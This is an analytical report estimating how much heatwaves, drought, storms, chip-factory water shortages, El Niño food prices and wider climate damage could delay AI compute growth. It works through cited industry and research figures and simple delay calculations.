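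Pachocki thinks a sudden series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He compares it to mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when one of them began solving many at once. Simple ideas in machine learning have gone unnoticed for years, so a model that can spot them might improve pretraining with few new chips. But Pachocki acknowledges that his field relies more on experiments than mathematics does. A new training method has to work in an actual training run, whereas a mathematician can check a proof without building anything.

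The evidence from late 2026 therefore doesn't meet the condition. AI is speeding up AI research, perhaps substantially at Anthropic, but no company has shown that the speed-up would continue if its research compute stopped growing. A funding shortage in 2027 would probably still slow progress, though by less than it would have when people did all the research. How long that will remain true is very uncertain. In August 2025 experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

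## Can heat, drought and storms interrupt the making and running of AI hardware?

AI needs working chips, so extreme weather could slow its progress even if algorithms keep improving. It could shut down or destroy chips that companies already own, or stop factories from making new ones. Stopping the factories would be much more serious, because the world has thousands of data centres but only a few factories that make advanced AI chips.

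### How much delay does lost capacity cause?

If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and bad weather removes a share *L* of it, the delay in years is

−log(1 − *L*) / log *g*

With compute growing 2.5 times a year, losing 2% of it sets growth back about 8 days, and losing 10% sets it back about six weeks. Even losing half would set it back only about nine months.

Losses that recur every year don't accumulate. If the weather always keeps 2% of chips idle, compute stays 2% below its trend and runs 8 days late, but it doesn't fall another 8 days behind each year. Destroyed chips also matter less as new ones arrive. If 2% of the world's chips were destroyed today, they would have made up only 0.8% of next year's stock, so the delay would shrink to about 3 days by then.

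The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that stock grows 2.5 times in 2026, the 1.1 million at the Colossus 2 data center will be about 2% of it, and a storm that destroyed the site would delay the world's growth in compute by about 8 days. The companies that use the site would be set back much further. A developer that lost a fifth of its compute would be three months behind until it could rent replacements.

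### Heat and cooling

A data centre turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, and AI chips concentrate that heat in a small space. A rack of AI servers can use more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of traditional servers, according to Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026). Cooling equipment uses more electricity on hot days. Suppose a site can draw 1,000 megawatts and normally uses 150 of them for cooling. If a heatwave raises that to 200, the servers get 800 megawatts instead of 850, or about 6% less. Over ten six-hour afternoons like this, the site would lose the equivalent of three and a half hours of full output.

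A complete cooling failure is much worse, because the operator has to shut the servers down before they overheat. On 15 July 2026 a Google data centre in the Netherlands lost its cooling. According to Google Cloud's timeline (2026), network switches passed 60°C at 17:05, and Google began shutting equipment down at 19:00. Cooling had recovered by 21:24, but the last customers' systems didn't recover until 02:36 the next day. The outage lasted 14 hours and 55 minutes, or 0.17% of a year. w.media's *Electrical fault knocked out Google Cloud’s Netherlands zone* (2026) attributes the failure to a fault on the electricity grid rather than to heat.

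Hot weather caused cooling failures at Google and Oracle sites in London in July 2022, on the day the temperature in Britain first passed 40°C. DatacenterDynamics' *Cooling failure brings down Google Cloud data center in London* reports that Google's outage began at 18:13, lasted until at least 22:00 and affected only a small number of customers. A cooling failure also knocked out Amazon services in Northern Virginia in May 2026, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026).

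New hardware copes with heat better. Nvidia designed its Vera Rubin systems to run on cooling water that enters at 45°C. Even on a 40°C day the outside air is cooler than that, so fans and radiators can remove the heat without refrigeration. Older, air-cooled servers don't get this benefit, and liquid cooling can leak. Swiss Re cites a 15-year study by the insurer FM in which liquids caused nearly 24% of the cost of data-centre losses, with leaks from newer cooling systems responsible for about 10%.

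An interrupted training run doesn't have to start again from the beginning, because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model and everything needed to resume. If they save one every half hour, a sudden power cut destroys 15 minutes of work on average, on top of the time the site spends offline. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, but the chips still spent over 90% of the time on useful training. Training speed also varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips slowed down in the midday heat.

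### Power cuts in the summer of 2026

Heat can also stop a data centre by overloading the grid. Hot weather increases demand for electricity to run air conditioning while making power stations and transmission lines less reliable. Bove (2026) reports in *This summer’s heat is a live stress test for data centers* that temperatures of 44.3°C forced French nuclear plants to shut down. In May, the US government gave PJM, the grid operator for northern Virginia and much of the eastern United States, emergency permission to cut power to data centres.

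PJM came close to an emergency on 2 July, when generating capacity suddenly dropped after demand had reached about 163 GW, just below the record of 165.6 GW. PJM called on expensive standby plants and avoided any outages, according to The Straits Times' *Eastern US power grid operator orders emergency curbs*. The next day, the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) extended PJM's authority to make large electricity users run their own generators. According to the order, conditions on the evening of 2 July had "nearly compelled" PJM to use that authority.

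Most data centres have generators, so in a grid emergency they usually run on diesel for a few hours. The department counts tens of gigawatts of backup power at data centres and other large sites, most of which the grid has never used. Power can also become too expensive to be worth using. Wholesale prices near the Virginia data centres passed $2,500 per megawatt-hour that week, compared with about $40 normally. At that price, a site drawing a full gigawatt would pay $2.5 million an hour for power, when owning and running a typical one-gigawatt site costs about $1 million an hour in total. An operator without a fixed-price contract might well pause its work, but even 20 hours at that price would add less than 1% to the site's yearly cost.

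Nobody seems to have published a figure for the AI compute lost to heat that summer, but it was probably tiny. Suppose PJM's region held a quarter of the world's AI compute and every data centre there had shut down for six hours on ten separate days, which is far more disruption than actually occurred. The world would have lost 0.17% of its AI compute for the year, or about 16 hours of growth.

How well the grids performed also depended a lot on what their owners had built. Texas broke its demand record in mid-July without emergency measures or a jump in prices, while the grid on the Great Plains needed emergency action. Storrow (2026), in *Extreme heat offers sneak peak of grid’s data center challenges*, attributes the difference to Texas's large supply of solar power and batteries.

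Backup power is least effective when a disaster affects a whole region. Floods in Texas in 2025 damaged substations and forced data centres onto diesel generators, while blocked roads delayed repairs. In those conditions, even a site with many generators can run out of fuel, water and spare parts at the same time.

### Drought, hail and tornadoes

Many data centres evaporate water to carry heat away, which saves electricity. In a drought, the local authority may limit their water supply, and Swiss Re warns that a site might then have to change its cooling method or shut down temporarily. Of 809 planned American data centres, 517 are in areas that had drought warnings in the past year, according to a Guardian analysis that Bove cites. Developers can install closed loops that reuse water. These usually need more electricity, which is scarcest in hot weather, although warm-liquid cooling reduces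 that problem.

Storms threaten the buildings more directly. Swiss Re estimates that over a quarter of American data-centre capacity may be in places with at least three days of large hail a year, and about 40% in places with at least three days of fairly strong tornadoes a year. Data centres have large, nearly flat roofs with many openings for pipes and cables, so hail damage can let water in. Much of the cooling and electrical equipment also stands outside. Wildfire is the main hazard for planned sites in Oklahoma, Missouri and Oregon, according to XDI's *2026 Global Analysis of Planned Data Centres for Physical Climate Risk* (2026).

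Developers have been moving into areas more exposed to storms. Risk & Insurance's *Data Center Insurance Capacity Strained as Average Project Values Surge* (2026), which summarises a report by the insurer Zurich, reports that 64% of data-centre capacity under construction is outside the traditional hubs, in places such as West Texas, Tennessee and Ohio. Developers go there for land and power, which is often sensible because a year's wait for a grid connection delays a site far more than a hailstorm is likely to. Stronger designs reduce the risk from weather. XDI estimates that 4% of planned American sites would be at high risk with few defences, but only 1% with advanced ones.

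Zurich's engineers note that a storm is unlikely to destroy a whole campus because the buildings tend to stand far apart. Swiss Re is more concerned, since a tornado can cross a campus and hit several buildings, and a regional disaster could affect many sites in clusters such as those in Virginia and around Abilene. Even so, individual losses have been small relative to what these sites cost. Zurich's *An evolving property market* puts the cost of one 2025 hailstorm, among the largest losses in Zurich's construction business, at $18–20 million. That is about 0.05% of the price of a one-gigawatt data centre.

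Severe weather may disrupt AI hardware more through its effect on insurance than through physical damage. Lenders often want cover for the full value of a project, and Zurich's head of construction insurance thinks the market can't provide that for the largest data center campuses. Allianz Commercial's *Data center boom ushers in a new era of infrastructure risks* (2026) calls comprehensive insurance a prerequisite for financing many large AI projects. If insurers withdrew from tornado-prone areas after one very expensive season, construction there could stop even if no more storms came. Zurich suggests insuring projects for the largest realistic loss instead of their full value.

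### Why the risk figures differ

Published estimates of the danger to data centres range from about 6% to 79%, mostly because they measure different things.

The 79% comes from First Street's *Climate risk in global data center markets* (2026). First Street sorted the world's data-centre capacity into 97 markets, such as Northern Virginia or Marseille, and checked whether each market exceeded a threshold for flood, wind or wildfire. If it did, First Street counted all the capacity there as exposed, so a data centre on a hill counted the same as one beside a river. First Street also puts 54% of capacity in markets with heavy drought or heat, such as at least 50 days a year above 32°C.

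This kind of exposure is a poor predictor of which sites will fail. London ranks as the second-safest of the 97 markets, yet its 2022 outages are one of First Street's two case studies. Engineers had designed the cooling for Britain's mild climate, so it failed at a temperature that sites in Texas handle every summer.

XDI (2025) estimated the risk to nearly 9,000 individual data centres, both existing and planned. IT Brew's *Climate crisis danger for data centers is real* reports that over 22% of the existing ones were at high or medium risk, but only 6.25% were at high risk, according to The Week's *Global data centres face climate risks, UP most at risk in India* (2025). For 2026, XDI put 154 of 2,595 planned centres, or 5.9%, at high risk, assuming that they had few defences against weather. "High" means that expected annual damage is at least 1% of the cost of replacing the building,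 excluding the servers inside. If all 154 were exactly at that threshold and all 2,595 buildings had the same value, the expected annual damage to the 154 would be 0.06% of the total value. Losing the same share of compute would set growth back by about six hours.

Malay Mail (2026) reports that severe weather caused about a third of all claims in Zurich's US data-centre construction business over the past three years. A third of the claims could still be a very small amount, though. The claims are also for buildings under construction, which are easier to damage because their roofs may be unfinished. Allianz looked at about $800 million of data-centre claims of all kinds from across the insurance industry and found that fire caused well over half of the losses, with natural disasters second.

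The World Economic Forum's *The $3.3 trillion climate question* (2025) projects that climate hazards will cost data centres an extra $81 billion a year by 2035 and $168 billion by 2065, with a cumulative total of $3.3 trillion by 2055. More than two-thirds of that total comes from extreme heat.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 79% of capacity, First Street | Markets prone to flood, wind or wildfire | Whether a particular site is in danger |
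| Over 22% of existing centres, XDI in IT Brew | Buildings at high or medium risk of damage | How much computing would stop |
| 5.9% of planned centres, XDI | Buildings with expected damage of at least 1% a year | Damage to servers |
| A third of claims, Zurich in Malay Mail | Weather's share of US construction claims | How large the losses were |
| $81 billion a year by 2035, World Economic Forum | Higher running costs, repairs and lost business | How much computing would stop |

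Several of these organisations profit from concern about climate risk. First Street and XDI sell risk data, while Zurich, Allianz and Swiss Re sell insurance. The Forum doesn't, but it based its estimate on data from S&P, which does sell climate-risk data. The claims records are probably the most reliable, because an insurer that misjudges them loses money. (Allianz also gives the 79% and 54% figures, but they match First Street's exactly, so they aren't independent confirmation.)

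Even the most alarming estimates imply fairly short delays. The Forum's analysis suggests that climate hazards could cost data centres 9.5% of their total asset value each year by 2055 if emissions stay high. For a $38 billion site, that would add $3.6 billion to a yearly cost of $8.5 billion. A developer with a fixed budget could then afford about 30% less compute, which would set the developer back four to five months. Most of the forecasts have superintelligence arriving decades before 2055.

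XDI also modelled 138 data centres across Europe and found that climate disruption would make them unavailable for almost 2% of the year on average. That is ten times the figure for direct damage alone, because it includes failures of nearby infrastructure, regional economies and suppliers. If this were literally true, a typical site would be offline for about a week every year. High-reliability data centres aim for less than two hours of downtime a year, so customers would surely have noticed. *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026* (Langer, 2026), written for the data-centre company Equinix, also cites an Uptime Institute report that outages have become less frequent for five years in a row. But even if XDI is right, a 2% loss would delay growth by 8 days. XDI expects the loss to triple by the end of the century, which would bring the total delay to about 25 days.

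### Water for Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, nearly all of them at the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A chip factory rinses each silicon wafer many times with extremely pure water, because a speck of dirt can ruin a circuit. Taiwan gets plenty of rain, but much of it comes from typhoons and early-summer storms, and its reservoirs are too small to store enough for several dry months.

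Taiwan's drought of 2020–21, its worst in half a century, had no visible effect on the supply of advanced chips, partly because the government stopped irrigating about 74,000 hectares of farmland. In 2020, for the first time in 56 years, no typhoon made landfall in Taiwan, and by the spring of 2021 several reservoirs were nearly empty. The government also cut supplies to large industrial users in the driest areas by up to 15%. TSMC brought in water by truck and reported no lost production, and its revenue rose about 25% that year.

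Another dry spell followed in 2026. By late March, one reservoir serving Taichung was about 30% full, and the authorities were reducing water pressure in Hsinchu at night. Tseng and Lee (2026), in *WRA raises Taichung water alert to green; Hsinchu remains at yellow*, report that science parks in both areas voluntarily cut their water use by 7%. AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive had considered using water trucks again that spring, but thought the shortage of skilled workers was a bigger problem.

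Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's water supply stable through September* (2026) reports that by June the government expected water supplies to remain stable through September, even though the reservoirs held only about one month of safe storage. The chip industry doesn't seem to have suffered much. In October the IMF raised its forecast for Taiwan's 2026 economic growth to 10.7%, which would be hard to reach if the country's largest exporter had been short of water.

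Taiwan is also making itself less vulnerable to drought. According to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan aims to finish water pipeline network in 2-3 years* (2026), the government hopes to connect the regional supplies so it can move water to areas that are short of it. TSMC reuses most of the water in its factories and has started to buy treated wastewater. A drought would have to be much worse than the one in 2021 to stop production, and the government would probably cut off many other users first.

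### Storms, quartz and copper

In February 2021 a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas power grid, and the local utility told Samsung to shut down its large chip factory in Austin. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over weeks or months, so a sudden stop can ruin unfinished wafers. The machines also need careful cleaning and testing before they restart. The power came back within days, but the factory took about six weeks to return to normal. Samsung estimated that the shutdown affected 71,000 wafers and cost it $270–360 million. The shutdown had little effect on AI because the Austin factory made older types of chip.

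In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, and stopped operations at the two companies whose mines in the area supply most of the world's exceptionally pure quartz. Chipmakers need this quartz because they cut their wafers from large crystals of silicon, which grow out of molten silicon in a quartz container called a crucible.

The larger producer, Sibelco, restarted about two weeks later, after losing about 4% of a year's production. No major chipmaker reported losing output, because crucible makers keep stocks of quartz. If the mines had been closed for a year, those stocks would have run out. Manufacturers could then have used synthetic or less pure quartz, at a higher cost and probably with more defective wafers.

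Copper is a slower and less serious problem. Chips contain copper wiring, and data centres use far more copper in cables and transformers. Chile mines about a quarter of the world's copper, much of it in a desert, so drought can reduce output. But if drought cut Chilean production by 10%, the world would lose only 2–3% of its supply. Copper is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, so developers could easily outbid builders and carmakers for what remained. Chilean mining companies are also replacing river water with desalinated seawater.

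### Why chip factories matter more than data centres

If every advanced chip factory stopped for a year, compute could stop growing for that year. The following table compares this with shorter stops and with losses at data centres. It assumes that compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year and that factories produce chips at a steady rate within each year. The last column assumes that factories return to the output they had planned once the disruption ends.

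| Disruption | Delay at first | Delay one year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of all AI chips destroyed | 8 days | 3 days |
| 10% of all AI chips destroyed | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| No new chips for one month | 3 weeks | 8 days |
| No new chips for three months | 9 weeks | 3½ weeks |
| No new chips for a year | 1 year | 3½ months |

In the bottom row, the delay shrinks only if companies keep expanding their factories during the stop. If the expansion stops too, the delay remains a full year, and if they have to rebuild the factories it could be several years. (Finished chips in warehouses would shorten all of these delays a little.)

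Destroying 10% of the world's AI chips would require wrecking several of the largest data centres, probably in different countries and climates. A three-month stop at a few factories in Taiwan would cause a longer delay than that loss. TSMC is building factories in the United States, Japan and Germany, but AsiaOne reports that most of its production will stay in Taiwan. The Taiwanese factories share the island's water and electricity, so a single disaster could affect many of them.

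Drought is unlikely to cause such a long stoppage because it develops over months, which gives the government time to ration water. A powerful typhoon arrives with only a few days' warning, but Taiwan has built its factories and power grid to withstand them and usually restores power within days. A major earthquake or a war could close the factories for much longer, but neither has much to do with the climate.

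## Could food shortages and wider climate damage slow AI development?

A failed harvest could slow AI development only indirectly, by pushing up food prices and then interest rates, setting off unrest and migration, using up government money, or destabilising a country that makes chips. There is fairly good evidence for the steps that concern food, but little evidence for the steps that lead from there to AI. A very strong El Niño in 2026 offers a partial test of these links.

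### The El Niño of 2026–27

El Niño is a natural warming of the central and eastern Pacific that changes rainfall around the world. It returns every two to seven years and typically lasts 9 to 12 months, according to *El Niño*, a guide from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Southern Africa, Central America and much of southern Asia usually get less rain during El Niño.

On 3 December the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) called the current El Niño the strongest since modern records began in 1950, according to CNA's *Supersized El Niño to persist into 2027, prolonging extreme weather risk* (2026). The American weather agency, NOAA, hasn't declared a record yet, WOKV's *El Nino reaches record strength* (2026) reports. NOAA's index is how far one region of the Pacific is above its normal temperature, minus the average excess across all tropical oceans. If the region were 3°C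 above normal and the tropics 0.7°C above, the index would be about 2.3. The Watchers' *El Niño reaches 2.0°C on NOAA’s index* (2026) gives a reading of 1.97 for August to October, just below the 2.07 for the same months in 1997.

NOAA subtracts the tropical average because ocean warming would otherwise make every recent El Niño look stronger than it was. Global temperatures also mix the natural cycle with the long-term trend. November was about 2.05°C warmer than the late 19th century on preliminary data, while long-term warming is about 1.4°C, according to the Romanian news report *El Niño a atins o intensitate record. Ce avertizează climatologii pentru 2027* (Ion, 2026). Greenhouse gases caused most of the 1.4°C. Much of the remaining 0.65°C comes from El Niño and other short-term variation, and will fade. Warming makes droughts worse because hotter air dries the soil faster, but the Pacific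 would have El Niños without it. A bad harvest in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of how much damage warming does by itself.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, warned in December that forecasters expect the most severe El Niño since at least the 1950s. Nairametrics (2026) reports that the OECD is concerned that wheat, rice and palm oil prices could stay high. The World Bank's food price index was 15% higher in October than a year earlier. But *World food prices extend monthly fall in November* (2026) reports that the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's index, which gives more weight to meat and dairy, was only 5.4% higher in November than a year earlier. That index had fallen for two months and was 17.6% below its March 2022 peak. El Niño can't explain all of the increase in food prices, because war in the Gulf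 has made fuel and fertiliser more expensive.

The world isn't short of grain. FAO expects the 2026 cereal harvest to be 3 billion tonnes, 1.7% smaller than the year before but still slightly larger than consumption. Stocks should reach a record 980 million tonnes, according to Halkın Sesi's Turkish-language report *Küresel gıda fiyatları kasımda üst üste ikinci ay geriledi*. That is about four months' use, though China holds roughly half and might not sell. Rice is more worrying. Its price rose 4.8% in November, and FAO's chief economist warned against complacency, according to the Brazilian outlet TNOnline's *Índice da FAO de preços de alimentos recua 1,3% em novembro* (2026).

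Families who lose their crops and can't afford to buy food can go hungry even when warehouses are full. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) expects El Niño to push another 49 million people into acute food insecurity, a lack of food severe enough to put lives or livelihoods in immediate danger, by the end of 2027, according to allAfrica's *Strengthening El Niño to Push 49 Million More People Into Acute Hunger*. About 225 million people in the 45 countries the WFP studied already faced it, so the total would be 274 million. Hindustan Times' *49 million more people at acute hunger risk* reports that the number of people affected would rise by 83% in Central America and nearly 75% in southern Africa. These estimates are uncertain, partly because aid cuts have reduced the WFP's household surveys from 1.1 million in 2024 to about 800,000 in 2025.

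AI investment has kept growing through all this. The OECD raised its forecast for world growth partly because of the AI boom, according to The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026).

El Niño could still affect AI. The Pacific will be warmest around December and January, and WMO's *El Niño set to become very strong* notes that the effect on global temperatures can be greatest in the following year. Southern Africa's main growing season lasts until March. The OECD finds that a strong El Niño can raise commodity prices for up to two years, so the worst effects on food may come in 2027 and 2028.

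### From food prices to interest rates

According to OECD figures, food makes up about 15% of consumer spending in advanced economies and 25% in emerging ones. Suppose raw commodities account for a fifth of retail food prices in an advanced economy. A 15% rise in commodity prices would then raise retail food prices by 3% and add 0.45 percentage points to inflation. Under a common rule of thumb, a central bank raises interest rates by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation, so it would raise them by about 0.7 points here.

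Each percentage point of interest adds about 4.5% to the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, so this increase would add about 3%. A developer with a fixed budget would get about 3% less compute, which would set it back 12 days if compute were growing 2.5 times a year. This estimate may be too high, because central banks often don't raise rates in response to a jump in food prices that they expect to be temporary.

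Central banks raised rates in 2026, but mainly because of energy prices. The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026) reports that the OECD thinks higher rates could slow the AI rollout. According to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *OECD'den yeni rapor* (2026), the OECD expects only small further rate increases, in places including the United States and the euro area, and a fall in G20 inflation from 3.9% in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028.

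AI hardware sales boomed through the last food price shock, despite other economic pressures at the time. World food prices reached their record high in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Energy prices and the aftermath of the pandemic added to inflation, and the US Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by more than five percentage points in 16 months. The total computing power of AI chips sold still grew about sixfold in 2023.

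But the big technology companies paid for those chips mostly with their own cash. Now that so much of the money is borrowed, the same rise in rates would do more harm. If food prices did delay AI by more than a few weeks, it would most likely be by triggering a credit squeeze among companies that already owe too much.

### Unrest, export bans and migration

High food prices contribute to unrest. Riots broke out in dozens of countries during the price rises of 2007–08, and expensive bread was one of the grievances before the Arab uprisings of 2011. Climate's contribution to this unrest is much harder to determine. *Climate Change & Longtermism*, Halstead's 2022 review, finds that researchers agree climate has so far caused much less civil conflict than poverty and weak government have. They disagree about how much that will change, but they expect the greatest risk in low- and middle-income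 countries, mostly through damage to farming.

Export bans can turn a modest shortage into a crisis. When one country stops selling grain abroad to protect its consumers, importers rush to buy elsewhere, and other exporters impose bans too. The price of rice roughly tripled within months in 2008, although the world harvest was good. India restricted rice exports again in 2023, as an earlier El Niño developed. The rice harvests of India, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam are all now on the OECD's list of crops at risk, so another round of bans is quite possible.

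The effect of any of this on AI is mostly conjecture. The unrest of 2008 and 2011 had no obvious effect on the supply of advanced chips. Migration might affect AI development if voters in rich countries reacted to new arrivals by restricting all immigration. Many AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, so companies there would find it harder to hire. But most people displaced by droughts and floods stay in their own country, and many factors besides climate shape visa policy.

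### Government budgets and attention

A food crisis in 2027 would come when governments had little money to spare. The OECD warns that governments have taken on debt to soften the energy shock, households have used up savings, and countries have drawn down energy stockpiles.

Spending more on food aid would probably not take much money away from AI, because private companies pay for most AI development. Food aid is also small compared with their budgets. The WFP sought $16.9 billion to help 123 million people in 2025, or about $137 each. At that rate, helping another 49 million people would cost $6.7 billion, which the five hyperscalers spend on capital projects in less than three days. A worldwide shortage of money isn't what limits the growth of food aid or data centres.

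Governments might also delay new power lines or become less willing to subsidise chip factories, although most now treat AI as too important to neglect. A crisis could even bring superintelligence forward, because diplomats dealing with famine and export bans would have less time to negotiate a deal to delay it. Nobody has good evidence on how large any of these effects would be.

### How much food do Taiwan and South Korea import?

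AI depends on Taiwan's chip factories and on South Korea, which makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Neither could feed itself without imports. Taiwan produces about 30% of the calories it consumes, and South Korea grows about a fifth of the grain it uses, including animal feed. Both grow most of their own rice but import nearly all their wheat and maize and most of their soya beans.

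Taiwan and South Korea can afford to pay more for imported food. Taiwan's farm imports cost roughly $20 billion a year, and its exports earned about $475 billion in 2024. If the price of those imports doubled, the extra cost would be about 4% of export earnings. South Korea is also rich enough to outbid most other importers.

This El Niño is also unlikely to do Taiwan and South Korea much harm, because it mostly threatens crops they don't rely on. Rice in southern Asia is in most danger, while American maize is cheap and plentiful. South Korea does buy a lot of Australian wheat, which is at risk, but it can buy wheat elsewhere. The 2021 drought showed that Taiwan's government will put chip factories ahead of farms if it has to choose.

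A blockade would be far more dangerous than a bad harvest, because ships bring food, fuel and industrial chemicals. But a blockade would take a war, and the link from bad harvests to such a war is the weakest part of the argument. Halstead finds some evidence that countries in civil conflict get into more military disputes with their neighbours, but struggles to see how climate change could be an important cause of war between the United States and China. Climate could play a larger part in a conflict between India and Pakistan, or India and China, though Halstead thinks other causes matter much more there too.

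### How much food could warming destroy?

Hultgren and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, measured how much farmers actually adapt to warming. Older studies tended to assume that farmers either wouldn't adapt or would adapt perfectly. Hultgren and colleagues collected yields of six staple crops from 12,658 regions in 54 countries. If two regions with similar climates suffer the same heat and one loses less of its crop, the difference shows how much its farmers have adapted.

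They found that each degree of warming cuts the world's food output by about 550 trillion kilocalories a year, or 120 kilocalories per person per day. Those figures imply a population of about 12.6 billion; for today's population, the loss would be over 180 kilocalories each a day. With moderate emissions, yields would be 7.8% lower in 2050 and 11.2% lower in 2098 than without the warming, according to *Staple crops yields face 'substantial losses' in warming world* (Viglione, 2025). Without adaptation and rising incomes, the losses would be only slightly larger, at 8.3% and 12.7%.

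If emissions are very high, crop yields would fall most in the wealthiest regions, by 41% by 2100, compared with 28% in the poorest, according to Stanford University (2025). Farmers in hot countries have already adapted to heat, whereas those in the American Midwest have chosen varieties that produce as much as possible in a mild climate. Taiwan and South Korea would be affected because they import American maize and soya beans, which are among the crops with the largest losses.

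Other research suggests the opposite. *Climate change threatens crop diversity at low latitudes* describes earlier projections in which yields fall mostly near the equator and farms in temperate countries may benefit. Many of those projections simulate how a plant grows, while Hultgren and colleagues extrapolate from past harvests. Jyoti Singh, a crop modeller at Columbia University, told Viglione that the two kinds of result can't be compared directly, and that past data can't cover every possible future. So it is still unclear whether rich or poor regions will lose more of their crops. It is much clearer that people in poor countries will be the ones who go hungry, because rich countries can buy food that they don't grow.

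Even with these losses, the world could produce more food than it does now. If yields would otherwise rise by 1% a year, they would be 27% higher in 2050, and a loss of 7.8% would leave them 17% higher. The UN expects the population to grow by about as much, so food per person would stay roughly the same, with much less of a buffer against a bad harvest.

The very high emissions scenario also looks unlikely. The UN projects about 2.6°C of warming this century if countries keep their existing pledges, according to Business Today's *‘Supercharging our weather..’* (2026). Halstead estimated a chance of around 5% of 4°C of warming under 2022 policies.

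### Why estimates of economic damage disagree

Bottom-up estimates of the cost of warming add together the damage from floods, lost crops, heat deaths, energy use and other sources. Halstead reports that recent bottom-up models put the loss from 4°C of warming at around 5% of world output. These models leave out tipping points, wars and most effects on economic growth, so the true cost is probably higher.

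"Top-down" studies estimate the statistical relationship between past temperatures and the output of whole economies. Some find losses of around 25% at 4°C of warming. This method can capture effects that nobody thought to list, but the results depend heavily on how long the researchers assume the damage lasts. The loss stays small if the economy recovers after a hot year, but accumulates if growth is permanently lower. An economy that grows 1.7% a year instead of 2% is 20% smaller after 75 years.

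Halstead trusts the bottom-up models more. Even with the 25% loss, an economy that would have grown 2% a year for 75 years would end up 3.3 times its present size instead of 4.4 times.

The best-known recent estimate was even higher for its date. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) estimated in *Nature* that by about 2049 climate change would make world income 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. Critics then found that faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan, had strongly affected the results. A separate critique argued that the study understated the uncertainty because it treated data from neighbouring regions as more independent than they were, when such regions have similar weather and economies.

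The authors retracted the paper in December 2025 after *Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). They told Retraction Watch that they broadly agreed with the criticisms and planned to submit a new version. Their revised analysis gave a loss of about 17%, with a wider range, and still found that damage by mid-century would cost more than cutting emissions.

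The retraction means the original 19% figure shouldn't count as evidence, but it doesn't show that the damage will be small. The retraction also matters outside universities because a network of central banks and regulators had just used the paper to update its climate scenarios, as EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* explains.

For AI, even the high estimates imply fairly short delays. Suppose that spending on compute falls by the same percentage as world output. The delay then depends on how fast compute is growing. The table compares the recent rate with a slower one, in which chips improve by 30% a year and spending rises by only 10%:

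| World output lower by | Delay if compute grows 2.5 times a year | Delay if it grows 1.43 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 17% | 2½ months | 6 months |
| 25% | 4 months | 10 months |

The figures in the table are based on gradual losses. A sudden 17% loss of output would be worse than the Great Recession in most countries, and lenders would probably stop funding data centres long before output fell that far.

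### Climate dates and AI dates

Most of the severe damage in these studies comes later than most forecasts of superintelligence:

| Period | AI forecasts | Food and climate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | The AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher | Most of the current El Niño's effect on food |
| 2030s | Scott Alexander's most likely scenario for superintelligence | More El Niños, on top of gradual warming |
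| 2042 | Surveyed researchers' 50% date for machines that do every task better | Yields perhaps 5% lower |
| About 2050 | Past most of the forecasts | Yields 7.8% lower, and output 17% lower in the revised Potsdam estimate |
| 2098 | The same survey's 50% date for full automation of every occupation | Yields 11.2% lower |

The 5% estimate for 2042 is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that none of the 7.8% loss has happened yet and that the full loss will occur evenly between now and 2050, at about a third of a percentage point a year. Ordinary improvements in farming would usually make up for that.

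If superintelligence arrives by the late 2030s, gradual warming has very little time to delay it, and only a sudden shock could do so. If the survey's later date is right, warming would have most of the century to cause damage, but people would also have more time to adapt.

### Several failed harvests at once

The most serious concern is that harvests could fail in several of the world's main grain regions in the same year. The same weather pattern can affect all of them, which makes this more likely than if they failed independently. Suppose four regions each have a 5% chance of a terrible harvest in a given year. If the failures were independent, all four regions would fail together about once in 160,000 years. If a weather pattern that occurs once in 50 years raised each region's chance to 50%, they would fail together about once in 800 years, which is 200 times as often.

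Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, give two ranges for the yearly chance that world food production falls 10% short. David Denkenberger's is 1–8% and Anders Sandberg's is 0.5–1.5%. If the chance stays constant, it adds up like this:

| Yearly chance of a 10% shortfall | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2034 | By the end of 2042 |
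|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, Sandberg's low end | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 0.9%, Sandberg's midpoint | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| 2.8%, Denkenberger's midpoint | 6% | 20% | 37% |
| 8%, Denkenberger's high end | 15% | 49% | 74% |

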